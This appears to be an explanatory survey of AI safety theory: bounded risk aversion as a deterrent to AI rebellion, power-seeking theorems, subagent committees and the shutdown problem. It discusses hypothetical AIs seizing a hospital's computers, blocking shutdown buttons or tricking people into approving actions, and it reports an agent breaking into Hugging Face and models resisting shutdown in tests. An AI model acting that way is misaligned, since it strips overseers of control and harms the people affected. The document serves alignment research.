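However rich the AI becomes, its utility never reaches 1. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay what they promised if it cooperates. It cooperates if 0.51 × (1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>) exceeds 0.5, so a promise of about $394 is enough. Spread over time, that is roughly 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would want a promise of 98 percent of the universe.

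Logarithmic utility would make the deal much more expensive. If the universe were worth 10<sup>30</sup> dollars and failure left the AI with $1 either way, an AI with logarithmic utility would demand about a quarter of the universe. Its utility has no upper limit, so a large enough prize can always tempt it. It also takes more risk as it gets richer. With less than $80, it takes the sure $40 over the even chance of $100, but with more than $80 it prefers the gamble. Under Forethought's function, an AI makes the same choice at any level of wealth, so trainers can reward the right answer without knowing how rich the AI considers itself. Such an AI is still an ordinary expected utility maximizer, so its caution doesn't require giving up independence or any other axiom.

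The deal works only while the AI considers payment more likely than a successful takeover. Critics worry that risk aversion will only delay a takeover attempt until the AI is almost certain to win. One critic also argues that an early, failed attempt by a less cautious AI would be a much clearer warning than anything people could learn through a deal. Thornley replies that such an attempt might succeed, and that people could buy safety research and admissions of misalignment before AIs become powerful enough to be almost certain of winning.

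Too much risk aversion also causes problems. An AI with a much higher α would rather take a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394. The function also gives losses very heavy weight, which could affect how an AI responds to the threat of shutdown. Forethought describes an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. Such an AI might refuse a very beneficial instruction that slightly raised the risk of a hellish future, or even drive humanity extinct to rule that future out. Forethought therefore advises companies against giving an AI both this risk aversion and an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

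### Training language models to avoid gambles

Nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so its caution would have to carry over from small bets. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on astronomically large ones. Before training, the model chose the safe option, which stood for cooperation, about 2 percent of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70 percent, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52 percent, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity to 39 percent. The effect is large given the gap in stakes, but even with the most effective method the model still picked the risky option in nearly a third of cases, so it is not a failsafe, as Zhang and colleagues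 acknowledge.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead gave a frozen copy of each model a description of a cautious character and trained the model to respond as that copy would. The training used open-ended decisions rather than menus of numerical gambles. They then changed the format of the test, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely". Across four kinds of risky choice, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the menus. On two Gemma models, menu training did as well or better.

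The character training had side effects. One Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it would still accept a favourable gamble. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, while their inclination to seek power changed only modestly. Impatience could complicate Forethought's plan to pay for some safety research years later, when people can judge its quality. If the $394 payment is delayed by five years, it has to rise to about $633 for an AI that discounts the future at 10 percent a year, and to about $3,000 for one that discounts it at 50 percent.

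Other researchers train models to avoid bad answers without referring to the AI's own wealth. An earlier method, RA-RLHF, improves the average reward of a model's worst outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that takes the desired level of caution as an input, so operators can change that level without retraining. Averaging the worst outcomes avoids the difficulty with zero, because scores can be negative and adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

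Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that ordinary alignment training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty already makes them more risk-averse. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent, and prompting did not remove the effect. The researchers warn that this could discourage worthwhile risks. For example, an adviser that refused every bet on the 60 percent coin would never lose a client's money but would forgo growth of 2 percent a round.

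## Whether composite agents would still seek power

An AI that avoids gambles, or that acts only when its subagents agree, may still want more computers and money, and may still resist when people try to switch it off. The reason to expect this is instrumental convergence. In the standard version of this thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that certain things, such as survival and resources, would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

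Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that this argument can run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Most people who seek money have no wish to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which might fail for a composite agent, as it does for Thorstad, if some of the agent's members care about the right things.

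### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. The power of a state *s* is how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

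Here *V*\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from *s* under reward function *R*, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out *R*(*s*) because the agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The fraction in front keeps power finite for agents that hardly discount the future.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use an example from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes:

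| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Pac-Man stays alive in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes lie to the right. If he can reach either fruit in one move and then stays there, being alive has a power of about 8.3, the average value of the better fruit, while being dead has a power of 5.

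Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If everything an agent could do from one state matches, after relabelling, part of what it could do from another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function give the second state more power than the first as give it less. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

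This result covers agents that act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli extend it to any "retargetable" decision rule, meaning one that people can point at different goals. The rule has a setting, such as a utility function, and the outcomes fall into two sets, A and B. The rule is retargetable from A to B if, for every setting that makes A more likely than B, *n* ways of swapping the values of outcomes make B more likely instead, and the new settings are all different. Then, among the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B.

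In the Pac-Man example *n* is 2, because whenever the ghost has the highest value, that value can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's. An agent can meet the condition without maximizing anything. One that picks an outcome at random meets it, since it survives two times in three whatever the outcomes' values are. An agent that always goes to the ghost does not meet it.

### Whether a committee is retargetable

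Some committees meet Turner and Tadepalli's condition as easily as a single agent does. A committee's setting is a list of utility functions, one for each member. Suppose the members draw lots and the winner decides. If most of them want the ghost, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's in every member's utility function makes most of them want the cherry. The same swap works if the committee instead adds up its members' utilities.

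A veto committee treats one outcome differently from the rest. Suppose the ghost is the default and the committee goes right only if both of its members prefer the same fruit to the ghost. If they rank the outcomes identically, they leave the default in four of six cases, like a single agent. If their rankings are exact opposites, they never leave it. Of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, both members prefer the cherry to the ghost in 9 and the apple to the ghost in 9. Four pairs belong to both groups, so the committee goes right in only 14. A veto committee can therefore fail the condition, and it behaves more like the stubborn agent as it gains members with unrelated tastes.

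The protection depends on which outcome is the default. If the committee already held the cherry, both members would prefer the ghost in only 9 of the 36 pairs, so at least one member would usually veto the ghost and Pac-Man would stay alive.

A committee that never leaves its default is also useless, because its members have to agree on something to get any work done. Developers want systems they can direct to many tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable. In the 36 pairs, the members' preferences are also assumed to be unrelated, but members with quite different final goals may agree about resources.

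### Two members who both want computers

Suppose an AI has one member that wants new battery designs and another that wants new medicines. They share 100 computers equally, and each computer produces one design a day, so each member gets 50. The AI could secretly take over 60 computers that belong to a hospital and split them equally too, which would give each member 80 designs a day.

Neither member has a reason to veto the plan. Their utilities add up to 160 under the plan and 100 under the default, and the product of their gains is 30 × 30 = 900, compared with 0 for the default. The hospital's patients lose, but no member objects on their behalf.

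A proof in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) suggests that such agreement could be common. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If a new position widens that range in every direction, every expected utility maximizer that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will strictly prefer that position and accept some risk to reach it. When every member of a committee would gain this kind of power, none will object.

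The members of a real committee share control, so each must also consider what the others would do with the extra power. If the medicine member expected to get 40 computers while the battery member got 120, it would veto the takeover. Distrust between members can therefore protect outsiders, but only until the members agree on how to divide the extra power.

### A member that values human control

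A third member that wants people to stay in control of their computers would veto the plan, because the default is worth 10 to it and the takeover is worth 2.

The other two can offer to use 20 of the stolen computers to build tools that help people supervise other AIs, which the third member values at 9. They would still get 70 designs each, and the third member would get 2 + 9 = 11. All three now do better than under the default, so the takeover goes ahead. If a member is willing to trade away its veto, the veto only determines how much the others must offer.

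The designers could prevent this by giving the member a large but finite penalty for any loss of human control and capping the total value it places on everything else. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and the cap is 100. No offer can then compensate the member for the takeover, however many computers the others gain. The member can still agree to a job with a one in 100,000 chance of losing control, because it counts that risk as a penalty of only 0.01, which the others can easily offset. Making the member refuse any risk of losing control would also prevent the takeover, but it would then block nearly everything, because nearly every useful action carries some tiny risk of that loss.

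Even this depends on what the member counts as control. If it only checks that a person has clicked an approval button, the other members can satisfy it by tricking somebody into clicking.

### The price of avoiding shutdown

Geometric rationality raises a separate problem, because an agent that dreads ruin may dread being switched off. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and faces a 10 percent chance of a shutdown that would leave it with 0.01. If it maximizes the expected logarithm of its resources, its position is worth as much to it as a certain

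$$100^{0.9}\times 0.01^{0.1}\approx 39.8$$

It would therefore give up about 60 units to remove the risk. An agent that maximizes its expected resources values the same position at about 90 and would give up only 10. The gap depends on what the agent thinks shutdown would leave:

| Resources after shutdown | Most a linear agent would give up | Most a logarithmic agent would give up |
|---|---|---|
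| 90 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 75 |

If shutdown left exactly zero, the logarithmic agent would give up almost everything. The bounded utility function that Forethought recommends is much less extreme. With α = 0.01, an agent facing a shutdown that leaves 0.01 would give up about 16 units.

Nash bargaining does not create this fear by itself, because it multiplies the members' expected utilities. If two members each had 100 units, valued them linearly and would get nothing without a deal, each would give up about 10 units, as a single linear agent would.

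Fear of ruin discourages an agent from starting a rebellion that would probably fail, but it also makes a reliable way of disabling the off switch more attractive. Designers who want the caution without the resistance to shutdown have to make sure that the agent does not count shutdown as ruin. For example, they could have it measure the resources of the people it serves, which would survive the shutdown. As the first row of the table shows, a logarithmic agent that expects shutdown to leave 90 units gives up hardly more than a linear one to avoid being shut down.

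Thorstad points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that a request to shut down also carries information. An agent that cares about human welfare should take an urgent request as evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and may then prefer to stop. This argument gives no reason to expect the same of an agent that protects only its own resources.

### What random goals can predict

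Turner's theorems rely on counting possible goals, and the count depends on how the model divides up the outcomes. In the Pac-Man example, splitting death into ten outcomes and keeping the two fruits would make survival best in only 2 cases out of 12. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem therefore face a dilemma. Either developers can solve the problem by telling AIs about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all its states much like a single shutdown state, in which case we can learn little about the agent's behaviour by counting states.

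Rearranged goals may also be very unlikely to arise. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could possibly have held the reverse values, but he could not easily have ended up with them, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him more likely to choose a crime. Training could likewise make some goals much more probable than others. Krakovna and Kramár included training in a later model by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad replies that this assumption leaves out how current systems generalize. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake merely because it has not seen one.

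As evidence that language models understand such things, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. GPT-4o refused to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up its research. Its refusal is weak evidence about what an AI will do when it acts on its own. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a benchmark, even though its training data probably included a lot of text about why people should not break into computers.

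Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and still finds little support for Bostrom's list. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. It also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose one of nine others. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it waits is nine in ten.

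This preference for later choices is not a desire to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more later choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, despite a one in six chance of death.

Gallow partly confirms only one item on Bostrom's list, that agents would preserve their own desires. An agent that keeps its desires can later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, whereas one that changes them will certainly choose *a*. There are therefore three possible outcomes: *a* with its desires kept, *b* with its desires kept, and *a* with its desires changed. If their values are random and independent, with the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. *A Timing Problem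 for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin objects more generally, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

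Tarsney thinks the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because many positions have no ranking in terms of power unless we know what the agent wants. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate any outcome, leaving the others with a chance of one third each. Another lets it raise the chance of any outcome to one half, leaving the others with one sixth each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers to eliminate it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to boost it:

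| | No extra power | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A committee of these two agents would behave like the pizza committee. As long as the outcome one agent dislikes is not the outcome the other likes, both would accept either kind of power in place of none. Once they had one kind, the agent who preferred it would veto swapping it for the other. The committee would therefore acquire some power even though its members disagree about which kind is best.

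The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost every maximizer would want to be able to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much less about AIs in a world like the present one, where many parties hold power and seeking more of it is risky. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. If several friends are so polite that each would accept any pizza the others suggested, they all have complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

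Thorstad's objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* applies most directly to composite agents. Self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its goals while conflicting with others, such as respect for people's wishes. To conclude that the agent will protect itself, one has to know all its goals, how much each counts, and how it resolves conflicts between them. The battery and medicine members have different goals, but both want more computers, so having two of them protects nobody. The member that values human control protects the hospital only if the others cannot win its consent by offering something in return. Having many goals therefore does not make an agent safe by itself, and some current models resist shutdown in tests.

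### Goals that leave room for other goals

Wentworth and Lorell have argued that instrumental convergence could also make AIs safer. Someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake does not mind if the oven melts afterwards. But if they go out to buy cocoa, they will try not to break the eggs or spill the milk, because they need those for the cake too. An instrumental goal comes with an unstated condition that the agent should not spoil its other plans.

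In a restaurant, this condition extends to other people. A chef who wants the restaurant to succeed does not know what customers will order tomorrow or what the other chefs will need. The chef therefore avoids wasting ingredients, leaves the eggs where colleagues can find them, and keeps plates clean for everyone. Because clean plates are useful for almost any dish, the chef keeps them available to others instead of taking them all, as an agent in the usual argument for power-seeking would.

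Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI that has instrumental goals but no final goal. It would avoid interfering with resources and plans that are useful for most purposes, and would make its own behaviour easy for others to predict. They have not yet worked out the mathematics of such goals.

The researcher Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Nothing in the example gives a chef a reason to care about a taxi driver in another city. Harms predicted that an AI with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and would learn to guard them from people. Wentworth replied that the AI would do this only where it did not interfere with a wide variety of other goals, and would leave the batteries and computers available for others to use. Harms then agreed that this approach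 might offer some hope if plans in a complex world share a natural set of limits, such as making only local and reversible changes.

In the same discussion, a commenter proposed a link with geometric rationality, in which an AI unsure what it would later want could maximize the geometric expectation over many candidate utility functions. Because a utility of zero under any one candidate makes the whole product zero, the AI would hesitate to destroy anything that some candidate goal required. But extra computers would raise utility under most of the candidates, so the AI would still have a reason to acquire them. It would spare the hospital only if at least one candidate goal depended on the hospital keeping its computers. Another commenter made a similar point using the example of a kitchen, where the chefs' consideration for one another benefits the cockroaches very little.

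## Whether vetoes and bargains survive learning and self-modification

In the example with the hospital's computers, the member that valued human control had a veto, but it gave way once the others offered it enough. If members usually gain by trading their vetoes, an AI built as a committee may turn itself into a single maximizer and lose the safety that the vetoes were meant to provide.

Wentworth originally thought that veto committees could last, but Soares persuaded him that they would not. Wentworth developed the argument with Lorell after Thornley entered a contest with a proposal to solve the shutdown problem using incomplete preferences. *Why Not Subagents?*, which resulted from that work, begins with another example about ordering pizza.

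### Trading vetoes

John and David share a pizza. They start with plain cheese and get three offers to exchange whatever they have for another kind, picked at random. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. The last three columns below show how often they would end up with each kind, out of 64 times, if each offer is equally likely to be any of the four kinds they don't have:

| | David's utility | John's utility | No contract | Contract | Randomized contract |
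|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract to give up these vetoes. They would then jointly rank all five toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

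In this case, the contract raises David's average utility by 1/64 and John's by 7/64, but it would be a bad deal for David if they had many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery. When David and John sign, they draw random numbers to decide whether each concession takes effect, with the odds set so that anchovy is chosen as often as before. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 2/3. Anchovy stays at 9 in 64, and 3 in 64 outcomes shift from mushroom to pepperoni. Each gains 3/64, and neither has to worry about how strongly the other feels about anchovy.

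The same method works whenever an agent prefers B to A and cannot rank C against either of them, which Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness. Becoming more willing to swap A for C makes C more common, while becoming more willing to swap C for B makes it less common. Some pair of swap probabilities balances these effects, so the only net change is that the agent gets B more often and A less often. Because the agent does better by its own standards when it fills such gaps in its preferences, Wentworth and Lorell expect it to keep filling them until no strong incompleteness remains.

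Weaker gaps in preferences can remain, but they make little difference. The committee with one pepperoni lover and one mushroom lover cannot rank the two single-topping pizzas, but it ranks both above cheese and below a pizza with both toppings. Its behaviour fits a utility function that assigns 0 to cheese, 1 to each single-topping pizza and 2 to the pizza with both toppings, as long as a maximizer may refuse swaps between equally good options.

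The argument also applies to financial markets, where traders resemble the members of a committee. If a market has strong gaps, some contract would benefit all its traders, and whoever arranged it could charge a fee. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask economists who deny that markets act like a single maximizer why they haven't gotten rich by arranging such contracts.

### What the contract takes for granted

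Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several weak points. David and John must agree about which offers are likely, or they may find no odds that appeal to both. They also sign a contract entirely for its future benefits but ignore the future when they trade, so they never accept a mushroom pizza in the hope of swapping it for sausage with a passing vegetarian. That combination makes sense if a designer or a training process sets their preferences in advance. If they instead planned ahead at every step, they would value each pizza partly for what they might trade it for later. Those values would change with time and new information, so the contract would have to cover a whole policy.

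The contract must also be enforceable. John has to let anchovy replace mushroom, even if David never gets a chance to return the favour. Without enforcement, John would do better to veto the change.

The argument needs one more premise to apply to a single agent with gaps in its preferences. The contract never replaces mushroom with pepperoni in any individual sequence of offers. It only replaces one of those two with anchovy, or anchovy with one of them. David and John can still see the benefit because each has a utility function and can average his utility over the sequences. An agent that has only a ranking with gaps has no utilities to average, so it needs some other way to compare gambles.

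Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the wedding album and which holds the Fabergé egg, and somebody then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances as the right one, plus a dollar, but however the coin landed, the person does not prefer its contents to those of the right box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues that the person must still prefer the left box. If this is right, a single agent with gaps in its preferences has the same reason to fill them at random as David and John have to sign the contract. Under the rival principle, which the paper rejects, the agent may leave the two boxes unranked, and it could leave the contract unsigned for the same reason.

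### Planning ahead with gaps

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) argues that a competent agent need not close the gaps in its preferences. Petersen's agent compares whole plans. A plan is acceptable if the agent now ranks no available plan above it. The agent picks any acceptable plan that it did not earlier rank below another acceptable plan.

Suppose such an agent has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. It rules out keeping the mushroom, because another plan leads to pepperoni, but it may stop at anchovy or go on. A veto committee that looked only one step ahead would refuse the anchovy and keep the mushroom. Petersen therefore blames the committee's losses on a decision rule that considers only the next step and never gives up the current option for an unranked one.

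Petersen proves that an agent following the planning rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds for an agent that makes a new plan at every step, provided the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. It holds without that condition for an agent that reasons backwards from the end. An agent that chooses one plan and sticks to it automatically avoids both mistakes too. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

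Gustafsson objects to rules that exclude an option because of an earlier choice. Once an agent has passed up the egg plus a dollar, it can no longer have that option, and the egg alone is not worse than the album, so Gustafsson sees no reason for the agent to rule out the egg. Thornley replies, in the discussion of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, that AI designers need to know what an agent will do, whatever rationality requires of it.

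The agent's gaps might still close in practice. Petersen uses "trammelling" for a process in which repeated choices shrink the set of options an agent finds acceptable, until it acts as if it could rank everything. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this won't happen if the agent knows what choices lie ahead. They compare the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

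Surprises can cause some trammelling. Suppose the mule passes up a large bale to walk to a bucket, and then finds a small bale beside the bucket. The small bale is worse than the one it gave up, so the rule makes it take the water, even though it cannot rank the small bale against the water. Petersen proves that this process is limited if the options fall into classes, where the agent can rank any two options in the same class but none from different classes. The agent can then still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. The mule's classes are hay and water, so at least two options stay open however many bales and buckets it discovers.

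That proof leaves out chance events. It also does not cover David and John's pizzas, because those do not divide into separate classes. David and John can rank sausage against everything but cannot rank anchovy against pepperoni. The proof fits the shutdown problem better, if an AI never ranks a future in which somebody presses the button against one in which nobody does.

### What an agent will pay for

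Wentworth replied that the set of acceptable plans is the wrong thing to protect. Suppose an AI finds two plans acceptable, one in which its operators press the button and one in which they don't, and it happens to pick the second. It may then carry out that plan by stopping anyone who reaches for the button. It could have picked the other plan, but that wouldn't help the operators. Wentworth therefore looks at revealed preferences, the preferences that best explain what an agent gives up resources to obtain.

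*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that an AI with a working shutdown button must have a gap in its revealed preferences. Suppose an AI can earn $1 million or $2 million if nobody presses the button. Its operators want it to work for the extra million, but they don't want it to spend anything on causing or preventing a press. If it were indifferent between a press and $1 million, and also between a press and $2 million, it would have to be indifferent between $1 million and $2 million, so no single ranking explains what the operators want.

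David and John's contract shows how the AI could lose this gap. If the $1 million replaces mushroom, the $2 million replaces pepperoni, and a pressed button replaces anchovy, the AI could get the button pressed in some cases where it would have earned only $1 million, and prevent it from being pressed in others where it could earn $2 million. The AI would make more money, and the button would be pressed as often as before. But the operators press the button when something is wrong, so they need it to work on those occasions, not just at the right average rate.

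Petersen answered that a few choices reveal little about preferences. The mule might pick water today and a large bale tomorrow, so an observer who inferred from the first choice that it preferred water would mispredict the second. Petersen holds that the rule preserves a gap in revealed preferences, because several options always stay open and the agent has no wish to shift probability from one to another. Wentworth was unsure that this rule solved the problem, but became reasonably optimistic that some rule could. As a next step, Wentworth proposed working through a case in which the agent gets random chances to manipulate the button and can commit itself in advance. The theorems on sure losses and gains do not settle that case.

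Thornley has a different answer, which doesn't require every gap to stay open. An agent following Thornley's rule compares two actions separately for each time at which it might shut down. If one action is at least as good in every case and better in some, the agent prefers it. Suppose blocking the button costs 1 unit of utility now but makes an early shutdown much less likely:

| | Total if it shuts down after one period | Total if it shuts down after two periods | Chance of the early shutdown | Average |
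|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer compares the averages and blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and it leaves the button alone because that option scores higher in both comparisons. Trammelling can turn a preferential gap into a preference, but it cannot reverse an existing preference, so Thornley expects the agent's preference for leaving the button alone to survive.

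The argument depends on Thornley's hypothesis that the agent always has to give something up to resist shutdown. If an AI could block the shutdown button without giving anything up, or as a side effect of profitable work, the rule might not require it to leave the button alone. The rule also doesn't determine whether the agent should take many useful actions. For example, an investment of 1 in the first period that returns 10 in the second leaves the agent worse off if it shuts down early and better off if it does not. Thornley acknowledges that the agent would probably need further principles to handle such cases.

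### Influence that follows good predictions

The members of a committee can also lose influence without signing anything new. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them and have different beliefs about the world. They want an efficient policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs. Critch proves that the machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It must also change the weights it gives them as evidence comes in:

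$$\frac{w_1'}{w_2'}=\frac{w_1}{w_2}\times\frac{P_1(\text{observations}\mid\text{actions})}{P_2(\text{observations}\mid\text{actions})}$$

Here *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are the starting weights, *w*<sub>1</sub>′ and *w*<sub>2</sub>′ are the new ones, and *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the parties gave to the machine's observations, given what it did. Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and the machine makes ten observations, to each of which the first party gave a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.4. Each observation doubles the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's, so after ten the ratio is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1. The machine now acts almost entirely for the first party, even though neither party's values have changed.

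They would agree to this because it works like a bet. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. An even split gives each only 20, and no robot with fixed weights can give both as much as the bet does.

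The deal is efficient only according to their own beliefs. If red and green are actually equally likely, each gets 15 on average and would have done better to share. Critch also assumes they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thinks Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should revise her estimate before betting. In practice, either might also lie about their beliefs to get a better deal.

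The veto committee designed for the shutdown problem deliberately uses this kind of bet to give control to whichever subagent was right about the button. The same mechanism could accidentally strip a safety-minded member of its influence. Suppose one member of a committee thinks that each day brings a 1 percent chance of disaster, while another thinks the chance is 0.01 percent. If they start with equal weights, then after 1,000 days without a disaster the bolder member outweighs the cautious one by about 21,000 to 1. A disaster on the next day would multiply the cautious member's relative weight by 100, but the bolder member would still outweigh it by 210 to 1. Designers can avoid this by giving the members the same beliefs and different values. The members would then always assign the same probability to what the machine observes, so their weights would never change.

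A member that lost most of its influence this way would have good reason to back out of the agreement. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a follow-up to Critch's paper, points out that making these bets explicit could help negotiations succeed only if the parties are still willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. With a permanent veto, the loser could block the other party's plans until offered better terms, so members cannot both settle such bets efficiently and keep unlimited vetoes.

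### Drawing lots for a leader

The researcher Cole Wyeth thinks that coalitions of bargaining subagents are unstable for a simpler reason. The members could pick one of themselves at random to take charge, which would turn the whole into an ordinary maximizer. Ngo answers that a random leader is usually far from efficient. If two members share a resource and each one's utility is the square root of its share, an even split gives each about 0.71, while an even chance of getting everything gives each an expected 0.5. The lottery is as good as an even split if their utilities rise in proportion to their shares, and it is the best they can do if they both want an indivisible prize.

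But an efficient coalition can still become a single maximizer. Critch shows that when the members have the same beliefs and can randomize, every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. The two members could therefore build a machine that maximizes the sum of the square roots of their shares, and it would split the resource evenly without further bargaining. The machine would serve them both, but neither would have a veto if it later went wrong.

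Ngo accepts that coalitions are unstable in one sense, because countries often fall into dictatorship. But Ngo adds that dictatorships tend to lose ground to other countries, so coalitions last in the long run. Another participant in the discussion replied that democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century, and that dictatorships could overtake them once AI makes most human workers unnecessary. Competition between countries also takes decades and works only while several countries survive. It would not help if the first very capable AI had no rivals and one member of its internal coalition took control.

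### Promises to earlier selves

A coalition inside an AI has no courts to enforce its agreements. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo admits that later versions of an agent could face great pressure to break promises made by earlier versions, especially promises based on mistakes. The earlier versions usually could not predict whether their successors would keep a promise, so they could not make their cooperation depend on it.

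Ngo nevertheless sees a reason to keep such promises. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. All the versions gain if they can trust one another, so many agents might settle on keeping their word. Old promises also tend to take a smaller share of an agent's resources as those resources grow. If an AI with 100 computers promises 10 of them to one of its goals, it gives up a tenth of what it has. Once it has a million computers, the same 10 are a thousandth of a percent. Ngo hopes this would let less capable subagents keep the influence they secured early on, much as a person's childhood goals still affect what they do as an adult.

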